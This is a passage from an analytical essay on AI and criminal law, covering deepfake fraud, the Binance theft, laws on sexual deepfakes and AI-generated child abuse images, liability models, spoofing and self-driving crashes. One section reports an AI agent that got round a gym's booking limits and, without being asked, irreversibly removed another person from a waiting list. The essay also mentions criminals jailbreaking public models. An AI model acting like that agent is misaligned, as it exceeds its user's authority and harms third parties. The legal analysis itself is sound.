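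Shares of money are even less stable, because one large case can outweigh thousands of small ones.

### The Arup video call

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. It asked for a secret transaction, and the employee suspected phishing. But a video call with convincing deepfakes of the financial officer and several colleagues persuaded the employee to make 15 transfers, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million), to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud about a week later after checking with head office.

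Hong Kong police announced the case in February without naming the firm, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. Police said everyone on the call except the employee was fake. A senior officer said he believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos and used AI to add false voices. The people on screen gave instructions but held no real conversation with the employee. Arup said nobody had broken into its computer systems.

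The email had raised suspicion, and the AI-generated faces overcame it. Most definitions in the table above would count this as AI-enabled fraud. It was still a business email compromise with a new second step, and the money left through ordinary bank accounts. A call to the financial officer on a known number would probably have stopped it.

The case is also much easier to classify than most, because the employee could describe a meeting that had never happened. A person who pays after reading a forged email has nothing similar to report. This one theft, of about $25 million, is close to the $30 million the FBI attributes to all AI-related business email compromise in 2025.

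### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which has since replaced 98% of the missing assets (Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026)). The FBI has blamed North Korea for the theft.

People were connecting the theft with AI before Binance had explained it. On 30 October, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported one commentator's view that the theft signalled a coming wave of AI hacking. Three days later, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) cited security experts who believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and manipulate people, which is a claim about the hackers' general habits rather than this theft in particular.

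Binance published its first account of the hack on 3 November, and Cabral (2026) covered it the same day in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*. The operation had begun in June. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two software engineers' computers, and eventually drained the money through a third engineer's computer.

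Ori Segal, the chief executive of the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that the methods were conventional. He listed a fake recruiter, a malicious file, a tampered tool for installing software, reused login details and a permission that let one engineer's account change too much. "None of it required a model," he said. Segal saw the victim's AI as the new element. He said an AI tool belonging to Binance helped the attackers get into two more engineers' computers on 20 October.

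Segal's argument about what the attackers needed holds up well on the published facts, since North Korean groups were stealing cryptocurrency long before they had language models. But it does not show what the attackers used. A hacker who wrote the recruiter's messages or the malicious file with a chatbot would leave no sign of it in Binance's systems. Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity on video calls, so he has a commercial interest in attention to fake interviews, but his view of AI's role in the attack does not obviously help him sell the software.

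The theft is hard to classify because an internal AI tool helped the attackers move through the network. That makes it AI-related under a loose definition, but probably not under one that requires AI to have made the crime possible. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, instead attributed the theft to employees' "vibe coding", or writing software by describing it to an AI system.

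The choice has a large effect on the totals. If Binance filed a complaint about the theft that mentioned its internal AI tool, IC3's definition would cover it, and the loss in that one complaint would be about seven times the previous year's total AI-related losses, as recorded in the FBI's 2025 report.

Segal also said that companies may learn of such attacks late because an engineer who ran a suspicious file during an interview has to admit to looking for another job to report it. He had no information that this had happened at Binance. He advised companies to promise in advance not to punish people who come forward.

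### Strong tools and slow criminals

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

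Studies of underground forums, including the work of Hughes and colleagues, describe much less capable use of AI. The security company Sophos searched four criminal forums in 2023 and, on two of them, found only about 100 posts on AI, compared with about 1,000 on cryptocurrency over the same period. Many of the criminals posting about AI were sceptical of it, or suspected that the "criminal chatbots" on sale were scams.

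These findings are compatible because they measure different things. The institute tested what the best models can do with their safeguards off, on a network with no defenders watching, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Europol, citing industry intelligence, says criminals often rely on public models that they have tricked into ignoring their safety rules. Real companies may also have staff who notice an intrusion and shut it down.

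Timing explains some of the difference. No model beat even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April 2026, so forum posts from earlier years could not have reflected that ability. Criminals also have less reason to change methods than the test results suggest. A fraudster with a working script and a steady supply of stolen passwords gains little from a better way into a hardened network, and would still find it hard to cash out. The Binance hackers, for example, took billions after spending months on fake interviews.

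Forums are also a poor place to look for the most capable offenders. Hughes and colleagues left out organised groups and state hackers, and someone with an AI agent that reliably breaks into companies has good reason not to advertise it. Anthropic found the extortionist with 17 victims by examining the account, and a forum search might never have found that person.

The low cost matters more for future crime than for the crimes recorded so far. At $168 an attempt, a single ransom of $500,000 would pay for nearly 3,000 attempts, and the attacker would not need the skill to make any of them by hand. If criminals get dependable access to models of that strength, their use could grow faster than annual crime figures can show. The FBI's count for 2025 appeared in 2026 and covers a year when no model had yet beaten even the institute's small network.

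## Sexual deepfakes and the new offences

The caller in Leeds broke a law that Parliament had passed long before voice cloning was cheap. Sexual deepfakes are harder to prosecute because in many places making and posting one was not clearly an offence. In October 2023, classmates of two American high school students took public photographs from the students' social media profiles and ran them through "nudify" tools, which generate a fake nude from an ordinary picture. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) reports that the students' families called for federal action at a hearing the following June. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025.

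### Laws written for photographs

Older laws against "revenge porn" mostly punish a breach of privacy, in which someone obtains an intimate picture and shows it to people who were not meant to see it. A deepfake reveals nothing private, because the scene never took place and the original picture may have come from a public profile. Italy's 2019 offence, for example, covers sexually explicit images intended to stay private, a description that fits deepfakes poorly.

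American states have passed various such laws since about 2013. Some, such as New York's, expressly cover digitally made or altered images. A 2022 federal law lets victims sue but doesn't mention fakes, and whether it covers them is unsettled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

Laws against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) are based on a different harm, the abuse that the camera recorded. An AI system can produce a realistic image of a child who does not exist. Nobody abused a child to make that image, so the police have no victim to find.

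Holding the maker of the tool liable is a separate difficulty, because a company can sell a nudify app before anyone has made an image with it, and at that point there is no offence for the company to be complicit in. An app that only makes fake nude images of people has fewer lawful uses than a voice-cloning program, but prosecutors would still have to connect its maker to someone's offence.

### When no real child exists

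American law on invented images grew out of cases about film and paper. The federal appeals court ruling *United States v. Anderegg* (Seventh Circuit, 2026) reviews those cases in order, and Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the ruling's full text.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover the sale of obscene work, but obscenity is a narrow legal category. Under the test from *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious value. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the state could not punish a man for possessing three reels of obscene film in his home.

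In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court held that states may ban CSAM whether or not it is obscene, because it is a permanent record of a child's abuse and the trade in it pays for more abuse. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed states to punish possession at home as well, since Ohio was trying to protect the victims rather than control what the owner thought.

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to computer-generated images that appeared to show a minor, even if no minor was involved. The Supreme Court struck that provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The government had offered four justifications, and the Court rejected all of them:

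- Abusers could use the images to seduce children. The Court answered that the government may not keep material from adults because a child might see it.
- The images might encourage paedophiles to offend. The Court found only a remote connection between the images and any abuse.
- Banning virtual images would help to eliminate the market for real ones. The Court thought the opposite more likely, because few people would risk prosecution for abusing a child if a fictional image would sell as well.
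- Prosecutors would struggle to tell real images from virtual ones. The Court held that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

*Ashcroft* left in place a neighbouring provision on "morphed" images, in which someone alters an innocent picture of a real child. Prosecutors now use existing child pornography law against people who do this with AI. According to the Justice Department's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison for using AI*, the defendant had admitted altering pictures of children he had access to and distributing real CSAM.

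Congress tried again in 2003 with section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which bans obscene images of minors whether or not the minor exists. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), another federal appeals court upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images, holding that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether the children depicted are real or fictional.

| What the image shows | Making or distributing it | Possessing it at home |
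|---|---|---|
| A real child's abuse | Crime | Crime |
| A real child's picture, altered | Crime; *Ashcroft* left the ban alone | Crime; *Ashcroft* left the ban alone |
| No real child, obscene | Crime under section 1466A | Protected, according to the Seventh Circuit |
| No real child, not obscene | Protected under *Ashcroft* | Protected under *Ashcroft* |

### The Anderegg case

Steven Anderegg is a Wisconsin man whose résumé described him as a software engineer with a background in AI models. In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor images that appeared to be AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In the messages, the sender explained how he had made the images. According to the government, Anderegg had installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it depict genitals, and typed prompts that produced hundreds of photorealistic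 sexual images of young children.

When the Justice Department announced the arrest, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM", which is only partly true in constitutional law. Prosecutors conceded that the images did not depict a real child, so they charged Anderegg under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and separately with transferring such material to a minor under 16. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the others. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal.

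The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet, which made this a matter of interstate commerce. The judges replied that the reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* concerned only films of adults, but the judges read the decision as depending on the films being in the home, not on what they showed. The government's remaining arguments repeated ones the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002.

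*Ashcroft* had left room for the government to show a stronger link between virtual images and abuse, but the appeals court found that the government had only restated its old case. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. The US Sentencing Commission reported that 43.9% of people convicted of possession had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or during their offence. We cannot conclude from this figure that the images caused the conduct, and the Commission had earlier reported that most research did not find that viewing such material, without other risk factors, causes sexual offences.

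The decision covers only home possession on facts like these, and it binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The result is odd because someone who uses an image generator makes and possesses the picture at the same moment, yet Anderegg may be punishable for producing at home an image that he has a right to keep there. The court did not have to decide whether that is consistent, since only the possession charge was before it.

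Two of the three judges added an opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance. They recalled Justice Clarence Thomas's warning in 2002 that technology might make it impossible to prove that an image showed a real child. The government might then, he said, have a compelling interest in banning a narrow category of lawful images. Von Spakovsky and Peluso (2026), in *Clarence Thomas offers a path to ban realistic AI child abuse images*, argue for a ban on those grounds. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, thinks the *Ashcroft* court could not have imagined AI-made material at this scale and calls for its reasoning to be reconsidered. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

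Thomas's argument depends on the government proving that people who possess real CSAM are escaping conviction by claiming that it is synthetic. *Anderegg* is a poor case for proving this, because everyone agreed that the images were synthetic. The two judges' other point may be stronger. Researchers found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If makers of such generators want real abuse images for training, AI images may add to the demand for real ones, and the Supreme Court's 2002 reasoning about the market would be wrong. The judges said the record before them was too thin to settle this.

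### The Take It Down Act

Adults in deepfakes are usually real and identifiable, so Congress could protect them without revisiting the ruling in *Ashcroft*. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people online without their consent, with separate offences for real images and "digital forgeries". For a real image of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone made or obtained it. That test would make no sense for a fake, so the forgery offence instead requires that the person did not consent to publication.

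A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered by AI or any other technological means, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. If it shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that:

- the defendant published it knowingly;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting;
- what it depicts is not a matter of public concern;
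- the defendant meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm.

The maximum sentence is two years. If the image shows a minor, the maximum is three years, and prosecutors must prove an intention to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to sexually arouse someone. Threatening to publish a fake is also a crime, with a lower maximum than threatening to publish a real image (18 months instead of two years where the victim is an adult). The Act does not cover CSAM or the obscene images covered by section 1466A, which older laws punish more heavily.

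The forgery offence covers only publication. A man who makes fake nudes of a colleague and keeps them on his phone does not commit it, and neither does the company whose app he used. A crude fake may also fall outside the definition of a forgery, however humiliating it is. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Act does not define "publish", so a court might decide that sending an image to one person in a direct message doesn't count. Judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

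Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. Miers calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The incentives do favour removal, because a platform that takes down a lawful picture in good faith is immune from claims over it, while one that fails to comply with a valid request risks action by the Federal Trade Commission. These incentives are a good argument against the removal rules but a much weaker one against the criminal offences, because prosecutors must prove every element of an offence to a jury. The Congressional Research Service sees room to argue that the removal rules do not cover forgeries at all, because they mention only "intimate visual depictions".

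### The first prosecutions

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. Prosecutors believe he was the first person convicted under the Act. According to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone. He harassed at least six women with real and fake nudes and sent a fake sexual video of one woman to her colleagues. He threatened to circulate such images unless the women's mothers sent him nude pictures of themselves. He also put the faces of local boys into sexual videos.

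Strahler received 15 years in prison. The headline of 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* links the sentence to the new law, but most of the 15 years must come from the other offences. The forgery charge in the indictment, as Court Watch describes it, was the adult version, which carries at most two years. The harassment began in December 2024, but the Act could not apply retroactively, so it could cover only the last few weeks before his arrest in June 2025.

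Two cases in New York will test the Act more directly, because it is the only law under which the defendants are charged. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that Cornelius Shannon posted at least 360 albums of deepfakes showing about 90 women, and that Arturo Hernandez posted about 113 albums showing about 50. Both men are presumed innocent. Some of the women are political figures, which may give a court its first chance to decide when a sexual deepfake is a matter of public concern. Each man faces up to two years in prison, far less than Strahler received, although prosecutors say Shannon's albums were viewed millions of times.

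The government has also used the Act to seize the domain names of sites that published fake nudes of famous women. American investigators shared their evidence with the French authorities, who arrested a suspect in Nice on French charges, according to the Justice Department.

### British offences and the tools

England and Wales avoided the *Ashcroft* problem in 1994, when Parliament extended the law on indecent photographs of children to "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs. Someone who makes or possesses a realistic AI image of child abuse therefore commits an offence even if the child does not exist. Britain has no equivalent of the First Amendment that would let a court strike the statute down.

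In England and Wales, it has been an offence since January 2024 to share an intimate image that shows, or appears to show, an adult without that person's consent. Since February 2026 it has also been an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. A man who makes fake nudes of a colleague but never shares them would therefore be guilty in England and Wales, but not under the American Act.

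Two proposed bans on tools for making these images were not yet law at the end of 2025. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of possessing, making, adapting or supplying an image generator "made or adapted" for producing CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. In December ministers promised to ban nudification tools as well. Ministers often bring an offence into force months after Parliament passes it (almost eight months for the offence of creating sexual deepfakes of adults), so anyone relying on either ban should check when it took effect.

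The generator offence has the same structure as the ban on articles for use in fraud, so it probably does not cover a general image model that somebody could misuse. Adapting such a model could be an offence, but prosecutors would have to prove that the adaptation was for abuse images. Components like those Anderegg allegedly added, which let a model depict genitals, might also be used to make ordinary pornography.

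One argument for such offences is the volume of material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds CSAM online and has it removed, reported 3,440 AI-generated videos for 2025, compared with 13 for 2024. Its analysts count material that would be criminal under UK law, drawing on their own searches and on reports from the public, police and companies. The total therefore depends partly on where they look and whether they can recognise a video as synthetic. Changes in searching alone are unlikely to explain so large an increase, but the figures do not show how many people made the videos or how many of the videos show real children. In 2023 the analysts also studied a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI images in a month, and judged 2,978 of the 11,108 they examined to be criminal.

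### Old offences or new ones

The European Committee on Crime Problems' *Compilation of National Responses to the CDPC-AICL Questionnaire* (Council of Europe, 19 September 2025) collects replies from 24 states about AI and criminal law, including liability. Belgium relies on general offences and lists several that could apply to deepfakes, including non-consensual distribution of sexual content, voyeurism, defamation and forgery. It does not treat the use of AI as an aggravating circumstance and saw no need for a new offence aimed at malicious AI systems. It also notes that the EU AI Act's duty to label deepfakes does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Most of the classmates and former partners in these cases fall into that group. Bosnia and Herzegovina also has no AI-specific provisions and describes its legislation as outdated for new forms of digital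 crime.

Italy took the other course four days after the date on that document. Law 132 of 2025 made it an offence to cause someone unjust harm by distributing, without their consent, images, videos or voices falsified with AI that could deceive people into thinking them genuine. The penalty is one to five years in prison. The offence is not limited to sexual content, so a cloned voice in a fake political confession could qualify. In most cases, prosecutors can act only if the victim complains.

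The same law makes the use of AI an aggravating circumstance for crimes in general, if the AI was an insidious means of committing the offence, hindered people's defences or made the consequences worse. Judges can normally add up to a third to the sentence. Italian prosecutors therefore have a reason to prove that a caller used a cloned voice, which prosecutors in Leeds do not, though they may often be unable to prove it. The rule is easier to defend when the offender used AI to do something an ordinary accomplice could not, such as deceive thousands of people at once, than when the offender used it to forge a single letter, where the rule punishes the choice of tool more than the harm.

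General offences do not need rewriting each time the software changes, and Strahler's case shows how much they can already punish. But he had stalked and threatened his victims. Someone who posts one convincing fake may have done neither, and courts may not extend an old offence to cover it. The case for a new offence is strongest there, because victims would have a crime to report and people would know in advance that posting such an image is illegal.

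New offences can become outdated quickly if they name a technology. Italy's deepfake offence covers only fakes made with AI, so it does not apply to an equally convincing fake made by hand in a photo editor. The American Act extends to fakes made by "any other computer-generated or technological means", but only if they are indistinguishable from a real image. The English rule of 1994 depends on whether the result appears to be a photograph, so it applies to today's image generators without mentioning them.

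## When a person uses or supervises the AI

James Strahler chose whose faces to put into his fake videos, so the videos were clearly his doing. Responsibility is harder to establish when an AI system does something its user did not choose, or when the user was supposed to be watching it and was not. A court then needs a rule for treating the system's actions as a person's, and has to decide what that person must have known to be liable.

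### Hallevy's three models

The Israeli criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy proposed three such rules in a 2010 article, *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, and later writers still use his terms in their arguments.

Hallevy called one of his models of liability "perpetration via another". It treats software as an innocent agent, like a courier who does not know what is in the parcel. The offender may be a programmer, who writes code that makes a factory robot set fire to the building at night, or a user, who orders a household robot to attack intruders. The prosecution must prove that this person had the full fault element of the offence. Hallevy accepted that the model does not work when a system commits an offence because of something it has learned for itself.

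Hallevy's "natural-probable-consequence" model covers offences that nobody planned. It applies to programmers and users who work closely with a system and ought to have foreseen what it would do. In his example, an autopilot designed to protect its mission kills the human pilot for trying to turn back in a storm. If the programmers or users intended no crime, they are guilty only if the offence can be committed negligently, as some forms of homicide can. If they set the system to commit one crime and it committed a different one, he would hold them responsible for the unplanned crime as if they had intended it.

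That harsher rule comes from the law on accomplices, where it is controversial. Some American courts convict a robber's lookout of a shooting that the lookout did not expect, if the shooting was a natural and probable consequence of the robbery. The *Model Penal Code* does not adopt the rule, and California abolished it for murder in 2018. In England, the Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* (2016) that foreseeing a companion's further crime is only evidence of an intention to assist it. Hallevy's model would therefore impose liability more widely than English law does.

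Under "direct liability", the AI system itself is the offender. Hallevy thought the conduct element was easy to satisfy, since a robot can move its arm. For the fault element, he treated knowledge as receiving and processing facts, and intention as pursuing a goal. By those definitions, a chess program knows where the pieces are and intends to win, which is a good reason to doubt that they capture what makes a person blameworthy. Courts have not adopted this model. Belgium's reply to the Council of Europe's 2025 questionnaire quoted the maxim *machina delinquere non potest* ("a machine cannot commit an offence").

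### A trading program designed to cancel

Deliberate use is the easiest case to prosecute, and the design of the software may help to prove what its owner intended. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit upheld the first criminal conviction under a 2010 American ban on "spoofing", which means placing an order on a market while intending to cancel it before anyone accepts it. Fast traders cancel most of their orders, so cancelling is not suspicious unless the trader intended to do so when placing the order.

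In 2011, Michael Coscia, a commodities trader from New Jersey, commissioned two trading programs. To buy cheaply, a program placed a small order to buy slightly below the market price, then large orders to sell. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices. The small order went through, and the program cancelled the large ones. It then reversed the process to sell its purchase at a higher price. A full cycle could take less than a second, and Coscia made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks.

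The programmer testified that Coscia had wanted large orders that would move the market without being filled. The code supported this account because it cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, once the small order had been filled, or as soon as anyone accepted part of a large one. A trader who wants to sell has no reason to withdraw an order because a buyer has appeared. Trading records from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange also supported the programmer's account, showing that about 36% of Coscia's small orders were filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones.

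Coscia's lawyers argued that the large orders were real, since anyone quick enough could have accepted them, and that other traders also program orders to cancel automatically. The judges answered that ordinary conditional orders are meant to go through if their conditions are met, whereas Coscia designed his to avoid going through. He received three years in prison.

Coscia's programs followed rules that a person had written, so they were not AI systems, and his intention was easy to infer from them. The simulated trading agents that King and colleagues described worked out the trick for themselves. If a firm used such an agent on a real exchange, the figures would still be lopsided, but they would show what the agent did, not what its owner wanted. Prosecutors would have to look at how the firm had trained the agent and what its staff knew. If the firm left the agent running after a warning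 from the exchange, the case would look much more like Coscia's.

Writing the software for someone else is weaker evidence of intent. American prosecutors also charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written a program for another spoofer, Navinder Sarao. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the remaining charges, and the government dropped the case in 2019.

Sachoulidou (2024) argues in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* that intention can be difficult to establish even when someone deliberately uses AI to commit a crime, because a person who does not understand how a system works cannot be sure, or even think it very likely, that it will carry out the plan. That may matter in legal systems that define intention partly by what the offender could foresee, but it matters much less under the American definition of purpose. For example, a man who shoots at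 an enemy from so far away that he will probably miss still means to kill him.

### The full fitness class

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man it called Andrew, who used an AI agent, OpenClaw, as a personal assistant. He asked it to book his morning gym classes, and it found a way to book them further ahead than the gym allowed. Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* gives the difference as several weeks, and ACS's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* gives it as months. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and raised the possibility of moving up. The agent replied that it had removed the person in first place while testing what it could do. It explained that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation.

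ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. The accounts disagree about what he said beforehand. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up the list, but in Schneier's version he only asked whether it was possible. Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack* reproduces a passage from ABC that describes the removal as something nobody had asked for. The difference would matter to a court, which would also want the gym's own records because agents sometimes report things that did not happen. None of these accounts mentions a criminal charge.

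Australia's federal Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. A person causes a modification if their conduct substantially contributes to it, so a prosecutor could argue that Andrew caused the removal by setting the agent to work. But the offence also requires that he intended the modification and knew it was unauthorised, and he learned of it only afterwards. His lawyers could add that the waiting list was not "restricted" data if the system really had no check on who could change it.

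Hallevy's instrument model fails for the same reason. Under his natural-probable-consequence model, the two requests have to be considered separately. Nobody would expect a request for a morning class to end in hacking. But by the time Andrew asked about the waiting list, the agent had told him that it had got round one of the gym's limits, so the risk was easier to see. Proving that he should have seen it would still not be enough, because the offence cannot be committed by negligence.

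The result would change if Andrew had told the agent to remove the person in first place and it had deleted the whole list. He would then have known he was causing an unauthorised change. A more serious offence in the same Code requires that knowledge but only recklessness about the resulting damage, so prosecutors could probably charge him over the whole list. It is much easier to hold someone responsible when a system exceeds a criminal instruction than when it exceeds a lawful one.

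As with the charity run in Leeds, his defence would also be weaker if he had read the agent's message and then asked the agent the next week to find him a place in another full class.

### Drivers who were supposed to be watching

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was employed to watch the automated system and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Vasquez had been looking down until about a second before the collision. A television programme was streaming on her phone, but her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been checking work messages.

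The investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one and disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

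In Arizona, endangerment requires recklessness, not just negligence, but the prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant caused a death. The plea therefore avoided a trial about how much Uber's engineering was to blame for Herzberg's death.

The other well-known American case involved a customer's car. In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot switched on. The car ran a red light at 74 miles an hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Data from the Tesla indicated that Riad had a hand on the wheel but had not braked in the six minutes before the crash. California prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt, and in 2023 he received two years' probation.

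In both cases, prosecutors could identify a defendant under existing law. Vasquez was paid to watch the road, and a driver using Autopilot remains responsible for the car. Sachoulidou, following the Greek criminal lawyer Maria Kaiafa-Gbandi, accepts this basis for liability as sound, because a system's unpredictability does not excuse someone whom the law requires to supervise it and step in. But she adds that the supervisor must have meaningful control over what happens next, and people watch a machine badly when they have to step in only once in many hours. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. Vasquez is a fair example, though her employer's failings do not show that she was paying attention.

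Britain has tried to settle the matter by statute. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies to vehicles that the government authorises as able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring them. The scheme's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that takes responsibility for how it drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", commits no offence that arises from the way the vehicle is driven, such as running a red light.

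The immunity does not cover duties such as insuring the vehicle. It also ends if the system asks the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. A licensed operator must oversee journeys with nobody in the vehicle to take over, as in a driverless taxi.

The company, as the authorised entity, is not automatically guilty of a driver's offences, such as causing death by careless driving, if an authorised car kills a cyclist. The authorities can fine the company, order it to make changes or withdraw the authorisation. The company and some of its managers face criminal charges if they give false safety information or withhold information, and the penalties are heavier if a death or serious injury follows. France goes further with a 2021 ordinance under which the manufacturer can be guilty of involuntary homicide if someone dies while the automated system is in control, but prosecutors must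 prove a fault in the system's design.

The British Act would not have protected Vasquez or Riad from prosecution. Autopilot needs a driver's constant supervision and Uber's car was still being tested, so neither car would have counted as an authorised vehicle. The Act also restricts firms from marketing a car as self-driving without authorisation, which addresses one source of confusion. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

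### What European governments say

The European Committee on Crime Problems, a Council of Europe body, asked governments in its questionnaire how their law would handle these situations. The replies give little sign that deliberate use poses difficulty. Malta regards AI systems as instruments or weapons in the hands of a user or programmer, and Finland points out that its provisions on murder, manslaughter and theft do not depend on the technology. Germany holds that people cannot escape blame by using a technical system.

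Belgium's reply is more pessimistic about everything else. Drawing on the legal scholar Vincente Kerkhofs, it predicts that most intentional offences will probably go unpunished unless somebody used or programmed the system expressly to commit them. It finds a user's legal position reasonably clear only when the user has total control of the system or none. The more a system develops after its release, the weaker the link between its behaviour and its creator.

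The committee also asked about the "negligence dilemma" that autonomous systems create. Everyone knows that an AI agent may do something unexpected. If that general knowledge is enough to prove negligence, anybody who switches one on is negligent. If negligence instead requires a person to foresee the particular kind of harm, nobody may be to blame when a system behaves in new ways.

| State | Reply on the negligence dilemma |
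|---|---|
| Germany | There is none, because existing rules on dangerous products apply |
| Finland | General principles identify the responsible person in most cases, and any exception must be narrow |
| France | Too early for special measures |
| Latvia | Settle the technical and supervision rules for automated vehicles first |
| Czechia | Worth exploring, with criminal law as a last resort |
| Georgia | Among the most acute problems in the field, but too early for international rules |
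| Lithuania | A complex issue, with no answers at present |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Measures needed, possibly including strict liability |
| Italy | Measures needed |

Germany's confidence rests on a Federal Court of Justice decision about a leather spray that had made customers ill. Scientists could not explain exactly how the spray caused the illness, but the court held that this did not matter so long as other causes could be ruled out. Germany would apply the same reasoning to an AI system whose inner workings nobody can fully explain.

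This approach deals well with causation but less well with foreseeability. The managers in the leather spray case had received reports of illness and kept the product on sale, so they knew what it might do. The developer of an AI system that causes a new kind of harm has had no such reports. The German approach should therefore work well from the second incident onwards, but less well for the first.

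The Czech reply comes closest to Andrew's case. It describes someone who gives a system a goal without considering that the system's own decisions about how to reach it are likely to cause harm. In the Czech view, that person should be liable if they could and should have expected the harm and taken care to prevent it, but not if they made a sufficient effort.

### How large the gap is

These cases suggest that the responsibility gap is real but narrower than the term implies. It does not exist where someone uses a system to commit a crime, and it closes quickly once a user or company learns what a system does and carries on. When a system kills or injures someone, a person who had a duty to watch it can also be held responsible.

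The gap is widest for offences against property and data, because most of them require intention or knowledge. Finland's criminal code punishes only intentional acts unless it states otherwise, and other countries take a similar approach. Careless driving that kills someone is a crime, but carelessly causing a stranger to lose money usually is not. Belgium's prediction is plausible for this kind of offence, although the same would be true of carelessness that involved no AI.

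Large organisations present a different difficulty because many people design, train, test and sell a system, and each may have made only a small mistake. Sachoulidou notes that this "problem of many hands" is older than AI and was a main argument for making companies criminally liable. German criminal law does not punish companies, and relies on a principle of joint responsibility to hold their managers liable. In the Uber case, nobody in management was charged, and the only defendant was the person in the car.

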